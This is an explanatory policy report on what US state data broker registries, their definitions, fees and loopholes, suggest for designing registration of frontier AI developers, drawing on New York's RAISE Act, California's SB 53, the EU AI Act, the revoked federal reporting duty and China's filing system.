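# What data broker registries teach about designing registration regimes for AI developers

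## What data broker registries are and why they bear on AI

A data broker registry is an official list of companies that sell personal data about people they have no dealings with. Six US states have passed laws creating one: Vermont, California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut and New Jersey. Under each law, a company must work out for itself that it is a data broker, then register and pay a fee every year. The older registries have run long enough to show where this approach fails. Their record is useful to anyone designing a register of the companies that train the most powerful AI models, because that register would also depend on companies coming forward.

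### What a data broker does

Datamasters, a company in Flower Mound, Texas, buys lists of people from suppliers and resells them for targeted advertising. The *Order of Decision* (2025) from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which runs and enforces the state's data broker registry, describes these lists. Under the heading "Alzheimer's", Datamasters offered 435,245 postal addresses, 247,113 telephone numbers and 86,758 email addresses. Other headings included addiction, bladder control and bad breath. The company also advertised a list of more than 20 million people with Hispanic surnames and a national database of 231 million names and addresses, at prices starting at $40 per thousand names.

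A person on the Alzheimer's list may never have heard of Datamasters, which licensed its data from other companies' databases. *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage* (Francis, 2026), a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, found that state laws differ in wording, but that under most of them a business's status as a broker depends on whether it has a "direct relationship" with the person whose data it sells. Roughly, a shop that sells its own customers' addresses has such a relationship and is usually not a broker, while a company that buys those addresses and resells them usually is.

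People cannot normally find out which brokers hold their data, because the data changes hands between companies. The FTC (2014), the US consumer protection agency, studied nine brokers and found that seven had shared data with another broker in the study. To trace their own record, someone would have to ask a retailer or website who bought its data, then ask each buyer the same question. The FTC suggested that Congress create a central website where brokers would identify themselves and describe what they collect. Congress has not done so, and the states have built their own versions. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) likewise explains that California has a registry because consumers have no direct relationship with brokers and do not necessarily know who the brokers are.

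Even people who looked for data brokers found an unrepresentative sample. Before any registry existed, the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had spent more than a decade collecting names from research, complaints and the press, and had found 180. Most ran people-search sites, which are easy to notice because they turn up when someone searches for a name online. According to the group's *Registered Data Brokers in the United States* (2022), Vermont's registry listed 238 brokers in 2019, and by July 2021 the Vermont and California registries together listed 540. Nearly half of those were marketing businesses, and only about a fifth were people-search sites. The group could not tell what share of the industry the 540 made up, because nobody knew how many brokers there were in total.

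### Registration, notification and licensing

Under registration, a company files information about itself and carries on with its business. In Texas, a broker submits a statement with $300, and the state issues a one-year certificate once the statement is complete, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Data Brokers*. Oregon checks applicants only slightly more closely. According to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Data Broker Registry*, officials confirm that the company has an active registration to do business in the state, and the company describes in under 600 characters how people can opt out. Oregon requires no fingerprints, background check or financial statements.

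Notification means reporting a single event, such as a data breach. For an AI developer, the event might be the start of a very large training run or a serious accident. A company with no such event files nothing, so an official who receives no report cannot tell whether the company had nothing to report or withheld a report. Annual registration helps somewhat, because the official can see when a company that filed last year has not filed this year, but it does not help with companies that have never filed.

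Under licensing, a company must wait for permission. An authority examines the application against some standard and can refuse it, as with new banks and new medicines. A licensing authority therefore needs staff who can judge the applicant, while a registry needs only staff who can check that a form is complete.

Actual laws mix these. From 1 January 2027, Connecticut will forbid brokers to sell or license covered data in the state unless they are on its registry, a sanction more typical of a licence. Vermont will require each broker to post a $20,000 surety bond, which the state can draw on if the broker incurs liability under the law. California's system is less like a licence. CalPrivacy's *Account creation, fees, and annual registration* tells brokers to register each January for what they did in the previous calendar year, so a business that began brokering in early 2026 first registers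 in January 2027 and can trade lawfully for about a year before its name appears. If an AI register copied that rule, a developer could train a model, release it and replace it before the company appeared on the public list.

### How the state laws developed

Vermont passed the first data broker registration law in 2018, in response to the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, and California followed in 2019. The fees and disclosures that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse described were modest. Vermont charged $100 a year, and California charged $400 by 2021. California asked brokers for little more than a name, contact details and whatever they chose to add about their practices.

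California's Delete Act of 2023 gave residents a way to use the state's data broker registry to have their data deleted. *Discussion and Possible Action to Amend Regulations* (Rosemblat, 2026), a staff memo to CalPrivacy's board, recounts that the Act moved the registry from the state Attorney General to CalPrivacy at the start of 2024. The Act also ordered the agency to build what became DROP, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, through which one request can reach every registered broker. A resident enters identifiers such as a name and an email address, and the platform hashes them, turning each into a code that is hard to reverse but is always the same for the same identifier. Brokers download the codes, hash their own records by the same method, and delete the records that match. They have had to do this at least once every 45 days since 1 August 2026. By the time of the memo, DROP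 held more than 345,000 active requests, and over 580 brokers had registered for the year.

Rosemblat put the cost of running the DROP platform and the registry at about $6 million for the 2026–27 fiscal year and recommended raising the annual fee from $6,000 to $9,500. The board agreed in August, as WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026) reported, and the new fee applies from January.

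Texas and Oregon both passed data broker registration laws in 2023. The Texas law took effect on 1 September 2023 and set 1 March 2024 as the first registration date, according to Mondaq's *Don't Forget to Register as a Data Broker in Texas*. Oregon's registration requirement began on 1 January 2024, according to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Registration mandatory for data brokers in Oregon starting Jan. 1, 2024* (2023). By June 2025 the state registries together listed more than 750 brokers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*.

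Three more statutes became law within five weeks in 2026. Connecticut's governor signed the first on 27 May. It closely follows California's law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* notes that it includes a deletion platform, due by July 2028. Vermont amended its law on 16 June. Technology Law's *Vermont Strengthens Its Data Broker Law* lists a wider definition, higher fines, the bond, and a new duty on brokers to find out who their customers are and what they want the data for. Vermont did not create a deletion platform, but it required its Secretary of State to study one and report by December 2028.

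New Jersey was the last state to pass a data broker registration law, and it did so the fastest. Legislators introduced the bill on 28 June and the governor signed it on 30 June, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026). The law covers more businesses than the other states' laws. Brandmeyer notes in *Data Brokers & Beyond* that it also requires "data collectors" to register, meaning businesses that do have a direct relationship with people and sell their data to brokers. Ten days after the signing, the state's regulator issued an alert that nobody needs to register until the registry exists. It expects the first filing period to run from 1 April to 30 June 2027, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule* (2026). At the end of September, brokers of political data were still waiting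 to see whether legislators would fix what the brokers regard as serious flaws, Greenwood (2026) reported in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'*.

Nevada is the exception because Francis found no duty for data brokers to register there. Its law defines data brokers narrowly and lets people tell a broker to stop selling their data, but there is no official list of brokers to send those requests to.

| State | Agency | First year | Annual fee | Newest rules start | Source |
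|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Secretary of State | 2019 | $100, rising to $900 | 1 January 2027 (amended law) | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse; Technology Law |
| California | CalPrivacy; Attorney General until 2024 | 2020 | $6,000, rising to $9,500 in 2027 | 1 August 2026 (deletion through DROP) | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse; Rosemblat; WilmerHale |
| Texas | Secretary of State | 2024 | $300 | 1 September 2023 (law in force) | Texas Secretary of State; Mondaq |
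| Oregon | Division of Financial Regulation | 2024 | $600 | 1 January 2024 (duty to register) | Oregon Division of Financial Regulation |
| Connecticut | Department of Consumer Protection | 2027 | $2,500 | 1 January 2027 (new law) | Future of Privacy Forum |
| New Jersey | Division of Consumer Affairs | 2027 (expected) | $5,000 to $1.5 million | 1 April 2027 (first filing period, expected) | Brandmeyer; Data Privacy and Security Insider |

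New Jersey's top fee, for companies that sell data on 4.5 million or more of the state's consumers, is 5,000 times the fee in Texas.

### Training runs, compute and frontier models

A register for AI could list companies or the large training runs that produce their models. The kind of model behind a chatbot is an enormous collection of numbers, which at first produce nonsense. A training run is the full process of repeatedly feeding the model a batch of text, images or other data and then adjusting the numbers slightly to improve its outputs. For the largest models, this occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

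Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Lawmakers who want to single out the biggest models have used figures such as 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware. Then 30,000 such chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 8.3 million seconds, or a little over three months.

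In law, a frontier model is a model trained with more compute than a threshold of this kind. A frontier developer is a person or company that trains one or has started to.

### Why compare the two

A broker gets onto a registry only if somebody at the company reads the definition, concludes that the company meets it, and files. Datamasters missed California's deadline of 31 January 2025. After CalPrivacy opened an investigation and contacted the company, it registered but denied being a data broker and said it did no business in California. The agency replied with a spreadsheet from the company's website that described 204,218 available records of students in the state. Datamasters eventually admitted that its suppliers had sent it Californians' data, but maintained that it turned away customers who asked for California lists. In the settlement that CalPrivacy approved in December 2025, the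 company admitted missing the deadline and neither admitted nor denied having been a data broker in the year in question. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this was evasion and how much was sincere misreading, but the distinction makes no difference to the registry's completeness.

An AI developer would likewise have to decide whether it meets a definition, and the answer may depend on a count of computing operations that no outsider sees in full. The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and if it rents them, the data centre's owner knows part of this. A regulator that relies on filings learns the count only when someone files. The developer also has to judge whether to include, for instance, failed training runs or the later retraining of another company's model.

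Large AI developers are easier to identify than data brokers. Brokers number in the hundreds and most are obscure, while few companies can afford 10^26 operations and most of those are famous. A regulator won't overlook OpenAI, but it could overlook a particular run, a model that a company built only for its own use, or a newcomer that has just crossed the compute threshold. For those cases, the history of the broker registries is a fair guide to what can go wrong.

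Whoever designs a register of frontier developers and large training runs has six questions to settle:

1. Whom should it cover, and what measure brings a developer in?
2. How should the definition read, so that a company cannot escape by reorganising itself?
3. What must a developer file, when, and who may see it?
4. How will the agency find developers that have not filed?
5. What penalty falls on a developer that stays off, and who pays for the enforcement?
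6. What is the register for?

A registry's purpose affects the answers to all the other questions about it. A list meant to inform the public still has some value if a tenth of the names are missing. Missing names do more harm in DROP, because a deletion request never reaches an unregistered broker, and the person who sent it has no way of knowing that.

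## What AI developers must already register or report, and what has been proposed

From 1 January 2027, New York will forbid a large AI developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" (one of its most powerful models) in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the disclosure system. The rule is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

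California requires the same kind of developers to publish documents and report accidents, but it doesn't keep a register of those developers. The EU and China require filings, but on different grounds from New York's. The US federal government had a reporting requirement for developers but dropped it.

### New York's register

A company meets section 1428's condition by filing accurately and paying. Although the ban makes the section resemble a licence, it contains no standard for judging a company and no power to refuse one. Connecticut's ban on unregistered data brokers, which starts the same day, works in much the same way.

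The section belongs to the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Hochul signed on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the agreed changes on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the original article with a new one.

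The new article changed the test for a large developer from compute spending to revenue. The December version set the threshold at $100 million in compute spending and also covered some cheaper models that a developer had distilled (trained on the outputs of a bigger model) at a cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the final version's revenue threshold is the same as California's.

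Whether a company must file depends on three linked definitions, all in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026):

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a weather model would not count however much computing it used. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
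- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computing. "Person" includes companies, partnerships and groups acting together, but not government bodies.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Because intention counts, a company becomes a frontier developer when a run starts, months before it has a finished model. Becoming a large frontier developer can take longer. Suppose a company earns $450 million in 2026 and begins a 10^26 run in March 2027. It does not have to file at that point. If it then earns $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and must have a statement on file to keep operating the model in New York. A start-up that pays for an equally large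 run with investors' money and earns little revenue might never have to file.

The definition excludes a company that only uses or hosts someone else's model, because it has not trained one. Morrison Foerster also lists exemptions for accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research and for Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state.

The Act's drafting is inconsistent in at least one place. The ban in section 1428 applies to large frontier developers, but the paragraph that lets the state fine a company $1,000 a day refers to any person who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define. A court would probably read the two provisions together, but a company could use the inconsistency to contest a fine.

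The Act gives the work to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Hochul had proposed such an office in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), as Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported. The same agenda also proposed data broker registration, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*. Six states already require data brokers to register, but New York does not yet, so its AI register will come first.

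On 21 September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that DIGIT's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. The department's existing staff were already working on the law, and more hires were due within weeks, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, with hiring still under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

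The office may write regulations, including ones that add to what developers must report or publish. It appears to have issued none as of mid-November, so the first companies to register have had to rely on the statute and the portal.

Registration is a small part of what the Act requires. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon. Every three months, the developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

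Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the office about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that the Act's civil penalties apply to large developers. A small developer that ignores its duties therefore risks little, and the state has no list it could check to see that the developer is missing.

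### California's reports without a register

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its thresholds are the same as those in New York's RAISE Act, and Morrison Foerster found that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York gives them 72 hours to file an incident report. Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and does not require a disclosure statement.

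California therefore learns which companies are frontier developers from what they publish and report. This has the usual weakness of notification, since a company that publishes nothing may be either below the thresholds or breaking the law. New York will have the same difficulty with a company that never files. Once somebody identifies the company, however, New York, unlike California, can charge it with operating without a statement, without waiting for an accident or a misleading report.

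Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). As more states collect reports, they may want to pool them. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposed that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

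### Notification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission about "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. Articles 51 and 52 set out the procedure, which has applied since August 2025.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk class, if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of New York's. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass it in less than ten days.

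The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model passes the threshold or the day the developer knows that it will, whichever comes first. Companies plan their largest training runs and reserve the chips well ahead, so they often know before training begins. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also tell developers to estimate the total training compute before starting a large run. The Commission can therefore receive a notice before there is a model to examine.

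The developer may try to rebut the presumption when it submits the notice by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computing used to train it. If the developer has not substantiated the argument, the Commission can reject it, and the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model without a notice from the developer, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users in the EU. It can designate models below the 10^25 threshold this way, as well as models whose developers failed to notify it. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the class.

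The European system differs most from the data broker registries in its use of designation. The Commission can put a model on the list itself, while the registries list only companies that file. The Commission still has to learn that the model exists, which is easy for a product on public sale and much harder for a model that a company uses only internally.

### The federal duty that ended, and the framework that followed

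The US federal reporting requirement for frontier AI developers lasted less than fifteen months. President Joe Biden created it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies developing the most powerful models, or intending to, had to report on their training runs, their measures to protect the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used these powers to compel reports.

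The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, which California and New York later adopted, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered companies that owned computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

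In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the duty permanent, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have had to report every quarter on training runs and computing clusters above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. The department expected the rule to apply to no more than about 15 companies.

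Of all the systems described here, this one came closest to a register of training runs. It would have collected reports before a run started. It would also have collected information from both developers and the owners of the machines, so officials could have compared the two accounts when a developer rented its chips. Data broker registries have no second source built in. We don't know whether the comparison would have worked, because President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and the department never finalised the rule.

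In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order to establish voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The order came days before the bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also mentions the order. Participating developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

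Some observers think the voluntary review amounts to licensing anyway. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) bases this argument on events soon after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Competitors that saw Anthropic lose its best products have good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

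The argument is persuasive about the government's power, since the ability to take a model off the market is the most important power a licensor has. It is harder to say what the framework requires of developers. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Federal officials may well know more about the leading companies' models than DIGIT will ever learn from New York's form. But outsiders cannot see which developers the framework covers, and developers that have not been invited to take part have nothing to file.

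### Whether federal law will override the states

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. The main attempts to do so over the previous year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on the proposed statement, under which federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

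The administration argues that companies cannot sensibly follow dozens of different rules. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, replies that neither a president nor an agency has the authority to cancel a state's law. The courts have not settled the question. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled.

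A federal statute would be a more serious threat to section 1428, though how serious would depend on its wording. A June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have set aside, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Those laws would probably have included section 1428, which forbids a company to develop a model without a filing. A document from Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. Roll Call noted that the bill drew no distinction between federalising a state law and preempting it.

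Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower and would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A statement of a company's owners and addresses does not clearly fall into any of those categories, so New York could argue that its register survives even if its other reporting rules do not. On 19 November, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Sponsors were still rewriting the bill at the end of November, Democrats take control of the House in January, and New York's deadline will arrive before these questions are settled.

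### China's filing system

China's rules apply according to the service a company offers, regardless of the computing power behind it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of services that have completed filing. There were 302 by the end of 2024.

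The process is officially called filing, but it works much like a licence, because officials test a service before accepting it and companies generally wait for acceptance before a public launch. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a very large model used only internally would not need a filing. In New York, however, a large developer has to file before it begins to train such a model.

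| Place | What triggers the duty | What the public list shows | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Training above 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Developers that have filed | Starts 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| California | The same thresholds, for publication and reports | No register | In force since January 2026 | Morrison Foerster |
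| EU | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation | Models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 |
| US federal government | Training above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data), or a very large cluster | No register | Revoked January 2025 | Executive Order 14110 |
| China | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Services that have completed filing | In force since August 2023 | Interim Measures |

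### Two proposals for a register of models

The best-known proposal for an American register, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), came before all the US rules described above. It argued that officials knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about their largest models, and that even the companies could only guess at what their competitors were building. The first step it proposed was therefore to find out who was training which models.

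The proposal would require developers to register any model above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers would confidentially report the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office in a department such as Commerce or Energy, but would keep the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, giving businesses that buy AI services a reason to ask their suppliers for proof of registration.

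*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea at much greater length. Hadfield was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it adds little independent support to the first proposal. The paper gives four reasons for a register: to let governments monitor the technology, identify the models that existing rules cover, provide a basis for new rules, and develop expertise among officials. Developers would register models before public deployment and check their entries twice a year. The threshold would be high enough to exclude models already on the market in September 2024, and companies that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their turnover.

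Both proposals cite registration in other industries as a precedent. Hadfield and colleagues point to corporations, securities dealers, companies that handle civilian nuclear material and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues give more detailed examples. Corporations must name an agent to receive legal papers, so anyone suing them knows where to send the documents. Food facilities and drug manufacturers register with the Food and Drug Administration. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, known as REACH, suppliers register each substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year and provide safety data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material, and the Federal Select Agent Program keeps a database of organisations that handle certain dangerous substances.

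These examples show that registers are ordinary. They are weaker evidence that the proposed register would be complete, because several belong to much stricter systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly inspects manufacturers. The Select Agent Program inspects organisations to confirm their disclosures and requires background checks on key staff. McKernon and colleagues propose a register with no licensing requirement or mandatory standards, made up mainly of information that developers already have. The data broker registries, which have short forms and few checks, resemble that proposal more closely than nuclear regulation does.

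Hadfield and colleagues expect registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, which they claim as one of its main benefits, because evading such a light duty would give officials a reason to investigate. But a company's absence from the register is informative only to someone who already knows it should be there. Even then, as with the data broker Datamasters, an official may be unable to tell whether the company evaded registration or sincerely misread the definition.

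The duty on customers is the proposals' best answer, because it gives thousands of businesses a reason to check the register for a supplier's name. It would help most with models on open sale, because a developer could lose business if its model were not registered. The duty would have no effect on a model that a company trains and keeps for its own staff, and McKernon and colleagues would not require such a model to be registered, because they tie registration to public deployment.

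## How companies that sell personal data fall outside the definition

A company that sells personal data can be missing from a state's registry without breaking the law. In 2025 two campaign groups, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, identified hundreds of companies that had registered as data brokers in one state but not in others. CyberScoop's *Many data brokers aren’t registering across state lines, privacy groups say* reports that the groups did not accuse those companies of breaking the law, partly because the states define a data broker differently. A broker that deals only in Texans' data, for example, has no duty to register in California.

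Most of the lawful ways to stay off a registry depend on a few words in the statute. Those words determine who counts as a customer, how much of a company's income must come from data, which data counts, and which companies are exempt because another law already covers them.

### Customers, users and contracts

All six registration laws are meant to exclude businesses that sell data about people they deal with, but they define dealing with someone differently.

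Oregon's definition of "data broker", as Francis quotes it, has a broad exception for a business that collects information about any present or past "customer, subscriber or user". Someone who tried an app once in 2019 was a user, so the app's owner can sell data about that person today without becoming a broker. The exception applies wherever the data came from, so the owner could also buy that person's shopping history from a supermarket and resell it.

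Connecticut's law will not apply to a business that collects information about someone who is or was "in a contractual relationship with the business", or who is or was an investor, a donor or something similar. Nearly every app asks its users to accept terms of use, and courts often enforce those terms as contracts. If accepting them is enough, Connecticut's exception is about as broad as Oregon's, but if a court required something more, such as a paid order, the owner of a free app could not use the exception. Nobody has yet had to decide which reading is right, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

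Both exceptions are also ambiguous because they exempt businesses rather than particular records. A company with some customers in the state could argue that it doesn't have to register at all, even if it also sells data about people who aren't its customers. That reading would exempt almost every company with customers, so a court would probably apply the exceptions person by person.

Under California's regulations, a direct relationship exists only if the consumer "has intentionally interacted with a business" to obtain its products or learn about them. Even then, the business is a data broker for any data it collected outside that interaction. The app owner who resells a user's supermarket history is therefore a broker in California, even though the user deals with the app every day. Collecting data directly from a person does not create a relationship unless the person meant to deal with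 the business, so a company whose tracking software runs unnoticed inside another company's app has no direct relationship with that app's users.

Vermont's original law resembled Oregon's and gave examples of direct relationships, including past or present customers, users, employees, investors and donors. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to data brokers and personal information* (2026) replaces the examples with California's test, starting on 1 January 2027. It adds that a person who contacts a business only to exercise a privacy right has no direct relationship with it. Otherwise, a broker might claim a relationship with everyone who asked it to delete their data.

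California's wording is harder to exploit. In Oregon, a broker could launch a free app or a prize draw, sign people up as users, and claim the exception for all the data it held about them, including data it had bought years earlier. In California, signing people up would exempt only the sale of data they gave the broker through the app or prize draw. It is unclear whether any broker has tried this.

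Texas has no exception for customers. Its law covers personal data that a company "did not collect directly from the individual", so coverage depends on how the company got each piece of data. Francis thinks this test may be the closest in practice to the California and Vermont tests.

### A company's main business

Nevada's definition covers only a person "whose primary business is purchasing covered information" about strangers and selling it on. A retailer that sells data as a sideline falls outside this definition, no matter how many people's records it sells. Nevada has no registry, so the gap affects only residents' right to tell a broker to stop selling their data.

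Until 1 September 2025, Texas used a similar test to decide who had to register. Its 2023 law defined a data broker as a business whose "principal source of revenue" was handling personal data it had not collected directly. The legislature later removed that phrase, so it appears in CyberScoop's 2025 report but not in Francis's 2026 survey.

The old definition conflicted with another section of the same law, which limited the law to data brokers that met one of two tests over a 12-month period. The broker had to earn directly from such data either more than half its revenue or any revenue involving more than 50,000 individuals. The second test seems meant to cover big companies that sell data as a sideline, but it applied only to a "data broker", and the definition excluded companies that earned most of their money elsewhere. For example, a company with $1 billion in revenue, including $100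 million from data about ten million Texans, would have passed the 50,000-person test but could have argued that the test did not apply because it was not a data broker.

Brokers had used the discrepancy to claim that the law did not apply to them, according to a statement by the amendment's sponsor in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The state attorney general's office had asked for the amendment. In 2024 it had sent notices to more than 100 companies that appeared to have failed to register, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

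The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2121* (2025) amended the law by removing "principal source of revenue" and keeping the two revenue tests. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 131 votes to 2. The sponsor called the change clerical, but WilmerHale's *Texas Expands and Modifies Data Broker Registration Law* (2025) treated it as an expansion of the law. The difference could matter to a company that received a notice in 2024. If the legislature only corrected an error, the state can argue that companies whose data business is a sideline should have been registering since the first deadline in March 2024. If it expanded the law, their duty to register began in September 2025. Privacy World's *Texas Legislature Amends Data Broker Law to Broaden Definition* (2025) advised companies that had decided the law did not apply to them to reconsider.

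The revenue tests still leave out smaller sellers. The Texas Legislature's current law, *Chapter 510. Data Brokers*, defines "individual" as a resident of Texas. A company that earns 40% of its revenue from bought data about 45,000 Texans therefore does not have to register, even if it sells data about millions of people elsewhere. Vermont has no revenue test, but it excludes a sale of data that is "merely incidental to the business", without specifying how large an incidental sale can be.

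### Data that does not count

California, Texas and New Jersey cover any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person, and Vermont will do so from January. Oregon and Connecticut instead list items, such as a name, address, date of birth, mother's maiden name, fingerprint or Social Security number. These items count only if the business has "categorized or organized" them for sale.

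Each list ends with a catch-all, so the lists leave less of a loophole than they appear to. Oregon's catch-all covers other information that "can reasonably be associated with the resident individual". Connecticut's is narrower and covers only other information that would let a reasonable person identify the consumer "with reasonable certainty".

State definitions could treat the same file of phone locations differently. Suppose the file contains no names, only each phone's advertising number (a code advertisers use to recognise the device) and the places the phone has been. A phone that spends every night at the same house probably belongs to someone who lives there, so Oregon's catch-all probably applies. In Connecticut, the seller could argue that several people live in the house and nobody could be reasonably certain which of them owns the phone. Vermont's new definition avoids this dispute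 by including information linkable to a person's device.

Francis points out that Connecticut's law also has a mismatch between who must register and what they must delete. A company becomes a data broker by selling the listed items, but a registered broker must delete "any personal data" it holds about a person who requests deletion. If two companies hold the same unlisted data, one might have to delete all of it because it also sells names and addresses, while the other would not have to register.

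All the states exempt publicly available information. Texas counts as public anything that a business reasonably believes is lawfully available through "widely distributed media". It also exempts conclusions that a company draws only from several independent public sources, unless they reveal sensitive facts about someone. These exemptions help people-search sites, which take much of their material from public records. Connecticut's exemption does not cover profiles that a company creates by combining government records.

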